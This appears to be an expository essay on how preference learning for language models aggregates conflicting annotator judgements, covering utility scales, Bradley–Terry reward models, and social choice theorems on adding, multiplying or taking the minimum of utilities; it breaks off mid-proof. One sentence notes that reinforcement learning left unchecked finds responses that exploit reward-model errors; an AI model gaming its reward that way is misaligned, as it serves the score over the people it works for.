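# Comparing utilities between people and choosing an aggregation rule in preference learning

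## What is being combined when a system learns from many people?

In preference learning, a branch of machine learning, developers train a system on people's judgements about which of several outcomes is better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to shape how a model answers. Many people, called annotators, judge the model's responses, and they often disagree. One annotator may like a blunt answer to a medical question that another finds reckless. Training produces a single model, so it has to combine these judgements into one standard.

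Economists and philosophers have long studied this problem in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' votes, preferences or welfare into a collective result. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Its central object is the aggregation rule, a function that assigns one collective result to every possible combination of individual inputs. Examples include majority rule and dictatorship, in which one fixed person's vote always decides. Even with two voters and two candidates, there are 81 possible rules if the result can be a tie, so the choice of a particular rule needs a reason.

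The information collected from each person limits which aggregation rules a system can use. A ballot that names a favourite contains very little information, while a number for how strongly each person prefers each outcome contains much more, provided it is a meaningful measure of that strength.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility is a number that can represent either how strongly a person prefers an outcome or how good the outcome is for them. These can differ, as when someone prefers, on principle, an outcome that leaves them worse off. Decision theory, the study of rational choice by a single agent, uses utility to mean strength of preference.

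The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in that order represent the preference, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or equally well 1, 2 and 100. This is an ordinal scale, on which only the order of the numbers carries information. Averages on such a scale are meaningless because their ranking can change with the choice of numbers. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. An ordinal scale permits changing the 5 to a 10, which raises the second average to 5, above the first.

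Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed asking about lotteries to find out how far apart the holidays are in a person's preferences. The questioner offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, then varies the chance of Cardiff until the person has no preference between Bangkok and the gamble. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4, the gamble's expected utility (the sum of each prize's utility times its probability).

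The 0 and the 1 were free choices. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok lands at 4, and every new number equals four times the old one plus one. In general, if u represents a person's preferences over lotteries, so does

u′ = au + b, with a positive,

and nothing else of this kind does. The constant a changes the unit and b moves the zero, much as in the step from Celsius to Fahrenheit. What survives every such change is the ratio of differences: on both scales the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. A scale with this property is cardinal. If the zero is meaningful too, so that only the unit remains free, it is a ratio scale.

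Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when such a scale exists. Their theorem has four conditions on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
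- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the same chance of some third outcome C dilutes both.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the person always maximises the expected value of some utility function u. The only other functions that represent the same preferences in this way are those of the form au + b, where a is positive.

People's choices do not always satisfy the independence axiom. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a hundred-ticket lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2,500. This pair of choices violates independence, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent their preferences.

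The method has a further limit that matters more for groups. It gives each person their own scale but makes no interpersonal comparison, meaning it does not relate one person's utility level or gain to another's. Two people can rank the three holidays alike, agree on the 3/4, and make identical lottery choices, even though for one the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true and for the other from bad to quite bad.

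### From comparisons to a trained model

Language-model developers also use people's choices to assign numbers to outcomes, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF was the main focus in 2023, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) now treats it as one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers also fine-tune models on example answers and apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable solutions. Human preferences matter most for qualities, such as style, that are hard to express as a formula.

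*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. First, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The developers then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Some projects have also asked how strongly people prefer one response to another. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. But Lambert notes that there, as elsewhere, the developers reduced the answers to a binary label before fitting a model.

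The second step is an assumption that ties comparisons to scores. The Bradley–Terry model gives every response y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers y to z at

P(y over z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The log-odds of preferring y to z equal the difference between their scores. If three judgements in four favour y, the difference is log 3, about 1.1; if nine in ten do, it is log 9, about 2.2. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged.

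Annotators cannot score every response a model might ever produce, so in the third step the developers train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it lowers the loss

−log P(chosen over rejected),

which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Because the zero of the scores is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted them until the annotators' own model answers averaged 0. What the unit of a learned reward amounts to is a harder matter.

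Last comes the policy, the trained model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its responses earn high scores. Left alone, this process finds responses that exploit the reward model's errors, and a penalty therefore holds the policy near its starting point. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the starting model, the developers maximise the average, over prompts x and over responses y drawn from π, of

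r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. InstructGPT's final version also had a term that preserved its performance on ordinary text. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the same weight as 1/β, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty. They also give the solution for an idealised policy that can be any probability distribution over responses. In InstructGPT's notation, the solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 0.5, a score gap of log 3 raises the odds of the better response over the worse one ninefold.

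None of the four steps explicitly addresses disagreement. Yet InstructGPT's annotators, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Suppose that 75% of judgements favour response y over response z. Every annotator might lean towards y and slip a quarter of the time, or three-quarters of them might firmly want y while the rest just as firmly want z. Bradley–Terry fitting gives a gap of log 3 between the two responses' scores in both cases. In the first case, the gap estimates a preference the annotators share. In the second, as Halpern and colleagues argue, the fitting acts as an aggregation rule that nobody chose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and the researchers. Outsiders know less about today's leading models because, as Lambert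 reports, the balance between human judgements and judgements by other AI systems is not public.

### Adding, multiplying, or looking at the worst-off

Suppose instead that someone chooses the rule and has a utility for each person or group under each option. The discussion is mostly about three rules.

- The sum rule picks the option with the largest total, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. This is the utilitarian rule.
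- The product rule picks the option with the largest product, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, where each utility is a gain from a fixed zero point, such as what happens if the parties reach no agreement. It bears the name of the mathematician John Nash, who used it to analyse bargaining.
- The minimum rule picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility. It is the egalitarian rule, and the philosopher John Rawls defended a relative of it that settles ties by looking at the second worst-off, then the third, though Rawls applied it to basic goods and not to welfare.

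A small example shows how they differ. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024), a study of how people judge such choices, describes a health department weighing proposals that would cut the average cost of a medical visit for three groups of 33 people each. Under proposal P, the first group saves $1 and the other two save $101 each. Under proposal Q, every group saves $51. (A third proposal can be ignored because it does no better than Q for any group.) We can treat the dollars saved as utilities, with no saving as the zero point.

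| Option | Utilities of the three groups | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Q | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The sum rule picks P, and the other two pick Q. Moving from Q to P adds 50 for two groups and takes 50 from one, which raises the sum by 50. The product depends on proportional rather than absolute changes. Two groups roughly double their utility, which multiplies the product by almost four, but the remaining group's utility falls to one fifty-first of what it was, so the product falls overall.

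Taking logarithms turns the product rule into a sum, because the option with the largest product also has the largest total of log utilities. On that reading both rules add, and the product rule first compresses large utilities, so that a further dollar counts for less the more a group already has. The same idea yields a whole family of rules. For positive utilities and a number α of zero or more, rank the options by

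(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α),

and at α = 1, where the formula breaks down, by the sum of the logarithms. Moore and colleagues take the family from the economist Hervé Moulin and read α as the degree of aversion to inequality. At α = 0 it is the sum rule, at α = 1 the product rule, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum rule. (Their printed version leaves out the division by 1 − α. Above 1 the division is necessary, because without it the formula would favour the options with the lowest utilities.)

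In the health department's case, the best option changes from P to Q at an α of about 0.47, well below the value that gives the product rule. At α = 2, the best option is the one with the smallest sum of reciprocals, which is about 1.02 for P and 0.06 for Q. Nearly all of P's sum comes from the group that saves a single dollar, so the rule is already close to the minimum rule.

The choice is therefore one of degree, with the three named rules as points along a range. It also affects what training data must contain. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a population split in half over three responses, A, B and C. One half gives them utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. If developers pool the comparisons without recording who made them, every pair splits evenly, so a single reward model has no basis for preferring any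 response. The sum rule also ranks the three equally, since each has a total utility of 1. The product and minimum rules both select B, the compromise, but developers can apply them only if they have kept the two halves' data separate and learned a utility scale for each.

The arithmetic so far took the utilities as given and assumed that a dollar or a point means the same for everyone. Lottery choices don't supply that common measure, and a Bradley–Terry fit doesn't appear to either. Does measuring each person's utility on a cardinal scale settle whether to add the utilities or multiply them? Can anyone compare preference scales learned from different people? And how should developers combine conflicting preferences when they train a model that everyone will share?

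## Does a cardinal scale settle the choice between adding and multiplying?

A cardinal scale does not settle the choice, because it does not fix each person's unit or zero. Adding utilities requires a unit that everyone shares, and multiplying them requires a meaningful zero for each person. Lottery choices determine neither, so a researcher who knows only everyone's preferences over lotteries has no basis for choosing between the two rules.

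The standard route to this answer comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who extended Kenneth Arrow's work in 1970. Arrow had let an aggregation rule use only each person's ranking of the options. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Sen replaced each ranking with a utility function, which gives every option a number. In this literature, utility usually means how good an option is for a person, but the mathematics is the same if it means strength of preference. A set of utility functions, one for each person, is called a profile.

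Some features of utility numbers may reflect only the choice of scale, just as a shelf measures 100 in centimetres and about 39 in inches. Sen therefore required a rule to give the same collective ranking for any two profiles that differ only by a permissible change of scale. Which changes are permissible depends on what the numbers measure. With utilities derived from lotteries, we may multiply one person's numbers by any positive constant and add any constant, while leaving everyone else's unchanged.

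The requirement limits a rule to comparisons that hold under every permissible change of scale. These might be comparisons of levels (the first group is better off under Q than the second), of gains and losses (the first group gains as much from a move to Q as the second loses), or with zero (the first group is above zero under P). The more changes we permit, the fewer comparisons the rule can use. Morreau and Weymark (2016) object to the requirement in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, arguing that Sen's framework cannot tell a real change in people's welfare from a change of scale.

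### Changing the scales in one example

In the health department's case, proposal P gives the three groups utilities of 1, 101 and 101, and proposal Q gives each group 51. The sum rule picks P, while the product and minimum rules pick Q.

Multiplying the first group's numbers by 10 changes proposal P to 10, 101 and 101, and Q to 510, 51 and 51. The totals are now 212 for P and 612 for Q, so the sum rule switches to Q although nobody's preferences have changed. The product rule still selects Q, because both products have grown tenfold. The minimum rule also still selects Q, but a larger multiplier can change its result. With a multiplier of 200, P becomes 200, 101 and 101, and Q becomes 10,200, 51 and 51. The lowest numbers are then 101 for P and 51 for Q, so the minimum rule switches to P.

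Adding 100 to each of the original numbers changes P to 101, 201 and 201, and Q to 151 for everyone. The sum rule still favors P, by 50, and the minimum rule still favors Q. But the products are now 4,080,501 for P and 3,442,951 for Q, so the product rule switches to P. The product rule depends on proportions, which the addition changed. Moving from Q to P originally took away almost all of the first group's utility, and now it takes away a third.

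If only the first group's numbers rise by 100, P becomes 101 for everyone and Q becomes 151, 51 and 51. The sum rule still selects P, but the minimum rule switches from Q to P.

The table covers the scale assumptions that matter most here. "Yes" means that the rule's ranking stays the same under every change the assumption permits. In these changes, a is a positive multiplier, b is any constant, and a subscript i means that the value may differ between people. The product column applies to positive utilities, multiplied without adjustment.

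| What the numbers measure | Permitted changes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal scales, no comparison between people | Any increasing relabelling, separate for each person | No | No | No |
| Cardinal scales, no comparison between people | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | No | No | No |
| Ordinal scale with comparable levels | Any increasing relabelling, the same for everyone | No | No | Yes |
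| Cardinal scales with a common unit | auᵢ + bᵢ | Yes | No | No |
| Cardinal scale with a common unit and comparable levels | auᵢ + b | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate ratio scales | aᵢuᵢ | No | Yes | No |
| One common ratio scale | auᵢ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sum rule allows each person's scale to have its own zero, because adding a constant to one person's numbers changes every option's total by the same amount. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) point out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that the rule requires comparisons only of gains and losses. With two people, x beats y if one person gains more from moving from y to x than the other loses, however well off either is. Similarly, the product rule allows each person's scale to have its own unit, because multiplying one person's numbers by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same constant.

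Utilities derived from lotteries are cardinal but cannot be compared between people, and all three rules fail for such utilities. This does not settle whether another rule would do better.

### Why cardinality alone adds nothing

Arrow's theorem concerns five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia restates for Sen's framework:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Ordering: the collective ranking is complete and transitive.
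- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off under x than under y, x ranks above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preference always prevails.

With three or more options and ordinal scales that do not allow comparison between people, no rule meets all five conditions. Sen proved that this remains true when the scales are cardinal but still not comparable between people.

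The reason is that the independence condition makes the rule rank each pair of options from only two numbers per person. A cardinal scale adds information about the ratios between utility differences, but those ratios require at least three options. Take the first group's utilities, 1 for P and 51 for Q. An ordinal scale would let us relabel them as 0 and 1,000. A cardinal scale also permits this change, because 20u − 20 gives the same numbers. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the general formula for finding a multiplier and constant that reproduce any increasing relabelling of two numbers. Under the independence condition, a rule that ignores each person's unit and zero can therefore use only the order of that person's utilities.

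The theorems that follow also assume Pareto indifference, which means that two options tie if everyone has the same utility under both. Together with universal domain and independence, this implies welfarism, the position that only the list of utilities matters. Blackorby and Bossert report that if we also require weak Pareto and continuity (small changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking), dictatorships are the only possible rules when utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people.

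Welfarism is itself open to dispute. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, retells an example of Sen's in which a rich person's utility falls from 10 to 8 and a poor person's rises from 4 to 7. The cause could be a redistributive tax, or an accident in which a cheerful motorcyclist lands in a ditch while a miserable pedestrian enjoys the sight. A welfarist rule has to treat the two cases alike because the utilities are the same, but many people would judge them differently.

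### What a common unit makes possible

Suppose that one unit of utility means the same for everyone, but each person's zero is arbitrary. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that the sum rule is then the only welfarist rule that respects the scale and meets two ethical conditions. The first is anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who has which utility. The second is strong Pareto, which ranks one option above another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

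The health department's case shows how the proof works. Each group's zero is arbitrary, so we may subtract 51 from every number. Proposal Q becomes 0, 0, 0 and P becomes −50, 50, 50. Suppose that an imaginary proposal T, with utilities of −50, 50 and 0, ranks above Q. If we add 50 to the first group's numbers and subtract 50 from the second group's, T becomes 0, 0, 0 and Q becomes 50, −50, 0, so the list of zeros ranks above 50, −50, 0. By anonymity, 50, −50, 0 ties with −50, 50, 0, which is the original T. The zeros therefore rank above T, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning rules out T ranking below Q, so the two tie. Since P is better than T for the third group and the same for the others, strong Pareto ranks P above Q, as the sum rule does.

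The important step is the tie between T and Q, where one group's loss of 50 cancels another's gain of 50. A rule that cannot compare levels must count equal gains and losses equally, even if the group losing 50 is already the worst off.

Anonymity makes the weights equal. d'Aspremont proves that without it, strong Pareto and a common unit still lead to a weighted sum, at least wherever the weighted totals differ. This gives a second way to see Sen's impossibility. If a weighted sum gives positive weight to two people who disagree, and their units are not comparable, we may multiply one person's numbers until the total favours that person's choice. A rule whose ranking is unaffected by such changes can therefore give positive weight to only one person, who becomes a dictator.

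### What comparable levels add

If people's utilities have comparable levels as well as a common unit, the sum rule and the minimum rule are both still allowed, and so are many mixtures of the two. One mixture, due to the economist Kevin Roberts, ranks options by (1 − w) times the average utility plus w times the lowest, with w between 0 and 1. P has an average of about 67.7 and a minimum of 1, while Q has 51 for both, so this rule switches from P to Q when w passes one quarter.

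Robert Deschamps and Gevers narrowed the set of possible rules in 1978 with a theorem that applies to three or more people and adds four conditions to welfarism. The first two are anonymity and strong Pareto. The third, separability, requires that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. The fourth, minimal equity, is very weak. It requires only that when two people are in conflict and one will be better off than the other whatever happens, the better-off person does not win every time. Only two kinds of rule remain. One agrees with the sum rule whenever the totals differ, and the other is leximin, the tie-breaking version of the minimum rule associated with Rawls.

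Roberts's mixture fails separability because the person with the lowest utility may be someone the decision doesn't affect. The product rule is excluded because the scale permits us to add 100 to every number, and doing so changed which option had the highest product.

Eric Maskin showed in the same year that replacing minimal equity with continuity rules out leximin and leaves only the sum rule. Leximin ranks utilities of (1, 101, 101) above (1, 51, 51), but the ranking reverses if the first person's utility in the first option falls from 1 to 0.99, even though the other two people are still each 50 better off in that option. Whether such a jump is a defect is an ethical question, so Maskin's theorem does not refute someone who gives the worst-off absolute priority.

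d’Aspremont draws a conclusion from these results that he calls "disturbing". Take strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity, all of which the sum rule and leximin both satisfy. If only gains and losses are comparable, the conditions yield the sum rule. If only levels are comparable, they yield leximin. Two observers with the same ethical conditions could thus reach opposite verdicts on P and Q merely because they had measured different things. That is a strong reason to ask what a utility scale measures before drawing a moral from a theorem about it.

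### What a separate zero makes possible

The product rule needs something else. Suppose that each person's utilities form a ratio scale, but that the units are not comparable. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, determined which continuous rules are possible. If all utilities are positive and the rule satisfies strong Pareto, it must rank options by a weighted product,

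u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ,

with positive weights w₁ to wₙ. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and the result is the product rule.

This is the theorem about the sum in another form. If we take logarithms of positive utilities, multiplying someone's numbers by a constant becomes adding a constant to their logarithms. The proof with the imaginary proposal T then works for the logarithms and yields their sum. Under the product rule, halving one person's utility therefore exactly cancels doubling another's, whereas under the sum rule a loss to one person cancels a gain of the same amount to another.

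The product rule needs the restriction to positive utilities. If one person has a utility of zero, the product is zero, so utilities of 0, 1 and 1 tie with 0, 500 and 500. This violates strong Pareto, and Weymark and Tsui prove that no continuous rule can satisfy strong Pareto on separate ratio scales once zero is included. Negative utilities are worse because two of them multiply to a positive number. Utilities of −10, −10 and 100 have a product of 10,000, the same as 10, 10 and 100.

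A cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Weymark and Tsui show that when utilities can be any real numbers, weak Pareto, continuity and separate ratio scales together imply dictatorship. Their proof is long. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a shorter one, whose main idea can be shown with only two people, Ann and Ben.

Compare outcomes with the point where both have zero. An outcome worth 1 to Ann and −1,000 to Ben turns into one worth 1,000 to Ann and −1 to Ben if we multiply Ann's numbers by 1,000 and divide Ben's by 1,000. The zero point stays where it was. So the rule must place both outcomes on the same side of zero, along with every other outcome in which Ann gains and Ben loses. (They cannot all tie with zero, because some of them are better than others for both people.)

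Suppose the rule is cautious and ranks every outcome with one winner and one loser below zero. Then (0, −1), where Ann is unaffected and Ben loses 1, must also rank below zero, since (1, −0.5) is better for both and ranks below zero. By continuity, some small loss to Ann alone, (−d, 0), ranks above (0, −1), and some still smaller loss to Ben alone, (0, −e), ranks above (−d, 0). But (0, −1) ranks below (−d, 0), so if we multiply Ben's utilities by e, (0, −e) must rank below (−d, 0), which contradicts the previous step. Therefore, for one of the two people, every outcome in which they gain must rank above zero, whatever the other loses. A parallel argument covers that person's losses, and Nebel extends the result to all pairs of outcomes.

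This result depends on continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a head-count rule that ranks options by how few people fall below zero and lets one fixed person break ties. The rule uses only each person's ranking of the options and a zero point, and the tie-breaker is not a dictator because the head count can overrule them. But the rule is not continuous, because the count jumps whenever someone crosses zero, and it ignores how far below zero people are.

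Lottery choices do not reveal a zero of this kind. Nebel notes that the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Louis Narens have defended the view that welfare has separate ratio scales. In a later paper, *Extensive measurement in social choice* (2024), Nebel examines what follows if welfare can be measured the way length is, by joining objects together and comparing the results.

### Using an outcome as the zero

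Nash's version of the product rule avoids the need for a natural zero. It measures gains from one outcome, x₀, such as no agreement, and ranks every option x by

(u₁(x) − u₁(x₀)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(x₀)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(x₀)).

If we replace someone's utility u by au + b, the constant b cancels in the difference and the gain is multiplied by a. Every option's product is then also multiplied by a, so the ranking stays the same. In the health department's case, x₀ is the outcome with no saving. Adding 100 to every number also raises the utility of x₀ from 0 to 100, so the gains are still 1, 101 and 101 under P and 51 each under Q, and the rule still picks Q.

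Nash's form thus works with separate cardinal scales, without comparing people and without a dictator. It avoids Sen's impossibility partly because it leaves some rankings open. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) remark that their definition of it does not settle how to rank options that put anyone at or below x₀. More importantly, it violates independence, because its ranking of two options can depend on the utilities of a third. Suppose that fees would rise by $100 for every group if the department adopted no proposal. The utilities of P and Q stay the same, but that of x₀ falls to −100. The gains are now 101, 201 and 201 under P and 151 each under Q, and the rule switches from Q to P.

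A bargaining theorist would accept this, since a bargaining problem includes what each side can fall back on. d’Aspremont and Gevers explain that Nash's theory treats x₀ as an additional input. The matching version of independence then lets the ranking of x and y depend on people's utilities for x, y and x₀. With three outcomes, a cardinal scale adds information, because the ratio between a person's gains over x₀ does not depend on their unit or zero. For the first group, the gain from Q is 51 times the gain from P, and for each of the others it is 51/101 of the gain from P. The product of these ratios is about 13, which is above 1, so the rule picks Q.

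But if each person has two reference outcomes instead of one, the sum rule's ranking also stays the same when people's scales change separately. The usual method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, sets each person's worst available option to 0 and their best to 1, then adds. If the options are P, Q and no change, the first group's utilities are 0.02 for P and 1 for Q, and each other group's are 1 for P and 0.50 for Q. P wins by 2.02 to 2.01.

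Arrow objected that, under this method, adding an option that everybody considers the worst can change which option comes first. Suppose someone proposes a plan that would cost the first group $10 and the others $100 each. Everybody ranks it last, but it lengthens the other groups' scales much more than the first group's, so the difference between P and Q shrinks most for the other groups. Q now wins by 2.50 to 2.18. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection is weaker if the set of options already includes the worst outcome each person could imagine. Adding such a plan doesn't change the result under Nash's rule as long as x₀ stays the same, but the result then depends on the choice of x₀. Measuring how far P is above no agreement for each person, which a cardinal scale allows, doesn't establish that no agreement is the right place to measure from.

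### Are the two rules the same after taking logarithms?

Multiplying utilities ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms. If utilities are only ordinal, log u represents a person's preferences as well as u does, so neither rule has a stable meaning and the dispute between them is partly about notation.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are different, because the sizes of the gaps between them describe how a person chooses between lotteries. Suppose that three outcomes have utilities of 1, 51 and 101 for someone. An even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 51, so this person is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome. The logarithms of the three utilities are 0, 3.93 and 4.62. Someone who maximised the expected logarithm would value the gamble at only 2.31, and would prefer the middle outcome unless the chance of the best outcome was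 at least about 85%. The logarithm is not of the form au + b, so it represents a different attitude to risk.

Adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and adding their logarithms (the product rule) are therefore different rules. The sum rule trades one person's utility for another's at a constant rate, while under the product rule the rate depends on how much utility each person already has. No choice of units and zeros can make the sum rule's rate vary in this way.

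Whether to add or multiply can't be settled until someone specifies what the numbers measure, because adding one quantity can give the same ranking as multiplying another. If each group's utility, measured by lotteries, were the logarithm of the dollars it saves, and if these scales shared a unit, multiplying the dollars would rank the options the same way as adding the utilities. An official who multiplies savings and a utilitarian who adds utilities would then both choose Q. As d'Aspremont and Gevers observe, a utilitarian's aversion to unequal incomes depends entirely on how quickly each person's utility levels off as income rises.

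If utilities have a meaningful zero and a unit that everyone shares, the choice of rules becomes wider. D'Aspremont reports that, for three or more people with positive utilities, continuity, strong Pareto and separability permit any weighted version of the family of rules that runs from the sum through the product towards the minimum. Anonymity makes the weights equal but leaves the degree of aversion to inequality open, and in the health department's case the choice between P and Q depends on that degree. Settling it takes an ethical judgement or further premises, such as those of John Harsanyi's theorem, which lead to the sum, or the axioms of Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, which lead to the product.

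## Must an ethical rule ignore the units of well-being?

The theorems about adding and multiplying rest on Sen's requirement that a rule keep its ranking when someone changes the scale in a permissible way. Matthew Adler of Duke University calls this the Fundamental Principle of Invariance in the textbook *Measuring Social Welfare*, published in 2019. In a review of the book, Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, accepts the idea behind the principle but argues that economists have been applying a much stronger requirement. If that is right, the type of scale tells us far less about which rule to use than the theorems suggest. (Utility in this section means how good an outcome is for a person.)

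The case for the principle is that well-being has no natural unit, so a ranking of outcomes shouldn't depend on the unit a researcher happens to pick. Otherwise, the ranking could change with the unit, which would be like agreeing to run a distance in miles but refusing to run the same distance in kilometres.

### How Adler uses the principle

Adler favours prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian rule converts each person's utility w into g(w), where g rises more slowly as w increases, and ranks options by the total. Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, list the conditions that such rules satisfy: the familiar strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity, plus the Pigou–Dalton condition. Under this last condition, moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that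 it narrows the gap between them. The sum rule fails this condition because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

Infinitely many functions g would work. To choose among them, Adler assumes that everyone's well-being lies on one common ratio scale, so that Bob can be four times as well off as Ann but the unit is arbitrary. The ranking must then stay the same if we multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive constant, a condition that Nebel calls multiplicative invariance. Only one prioritarian family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, satisfies it. This is the familiar family that moves from the sum rule through the product rule towards the minimum rule as α rises, except that it excludes the sum rule itself.

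The Kolm–Pollak rules, which use g(w) = −e^(−λw) with a positive λ, are among the rules whose rankings can change with the units of well-being. In the health department's case, with λ at 0.01, proposal P scores −1.72 and Q scores −1.80, so P ranks higher. If every well-being number doubles, P scores −1.25 and Q scores −1.08, so Q ranks higher. Adler rejects these rules because of such reversals.

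### Doubling well-being or halving the unit

Nebel objects that doubling the numbers can mean two different things. Suppose that Ann and Bob have utilities of 45 and 45 under one option and 60 and 30 under another, measured in an arbitrary unit called a util. Suppose also that 50 utils is enough for a wonderful life, and that the rule gives extra weight only to utils below that level. In a simple version, each of those utils counts double.

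| Case | Option 1 | Option 2 | Threshold | Weighted totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in utils | 45, 45 | 60, 30 | 50 | 180 and 170 | Option 1 |
| Lives twice as good, in utils | 90, 90 | 120, 60 | 50 | 280 and 280 | Tie |
| Original lives, in half-utils | 90, 90 | 120, 60 | 100 | 360 and 340 | Option 1 |

The results make sense. When everyone's life is twice as good, nobody is below the threshold and the rule gives no reason to favour the worse-off person. When only the unit changes, Bob is still badly off under option 2. But the last two rows contain the same utilities, so a rule that uses only those numbers must give the same result in both cases.

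In a 1977 passage that Morreau and Weymark quote, Sen calls the requirement that an ethical rule ignore the units of well-being reasonable when the unit is halved, but "quite a restriction" when welfare rises generally.

Nebel traces the confusion to the habit of treating well-being as a number. A mass of 5 kilograms is a quantity, not a number. If it were a number, it would have to be larger than, smaller than or equal to a length of 4 metres, and it is none of these. Physical laws relate quantities, and the constants in those laws have units too. If we treat well-being in the same way, 45 utils and 90 half-utils are the same quantity, just as 1 kilogram is 1,000 grams. But multiplying 45 utils by the unitless number 2 gives 90 utils, a different quantity that corresponds to a better life.

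The constants in a rule then need units as well. The threshold is 50 utils, or 100 half-utils. The λ in the health department's case is 0.01 per dollar. If we count the savings in half-dollars, every figure doubles but λ falls to 0.005 per half-dollar, so λw stays the same and P still wins. The rule switches to Q only if the groups really save twice as much.

Nebel compares this with trees that start at one metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for a year and another for two years, and their average height is 3 metres. Bob grows two trees for 21 months each, and they average about 3.4 metres. If both grow their trees for twelve times as long, Ann's have the greater average height, because one of them has been doubling for 24 years. Nobody would conclude from this reversal that time has a natural unit or that the law of growth is meaningless. Measuring the original periods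 in months instead of years would also multiply the numbers by twelve, but the trees' heights would be the same.

Multiplicative invariance is therefore an ethical claim that changing everyone's well-being by the same proportion never affects which option is better. People dispute such claims. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm described how the French strikes of May 1968 ended with the same percentage rise for everyone, so that a labourer on 80 pounds a month gained 10 and an executive on 800 gained 100. The radicals felt cheated because the gap had grown. Someone who thinks the same way about well-being may accept a small inequality for a larger total, but reject the same choice when all the amounts are 25 times as large.

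### Lives below zero

Adler's choice also has a problem with negative utilities. If zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, a life of unrelieved suffering has negative utility. For such lives, the Atkinson formulas are either undefined or no longer favour the worse off, as Adler acknowledges. Nebel proves that, for populations of at least four people, no other prioritarian rule can satisfy multiplicative invariance across positive and negative utilities.

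1. Start with everyone at zero. By continuity, there is some loss w to the second person that exactly offsets a gain of 1 to the first, so (1, −w, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 0, 0).
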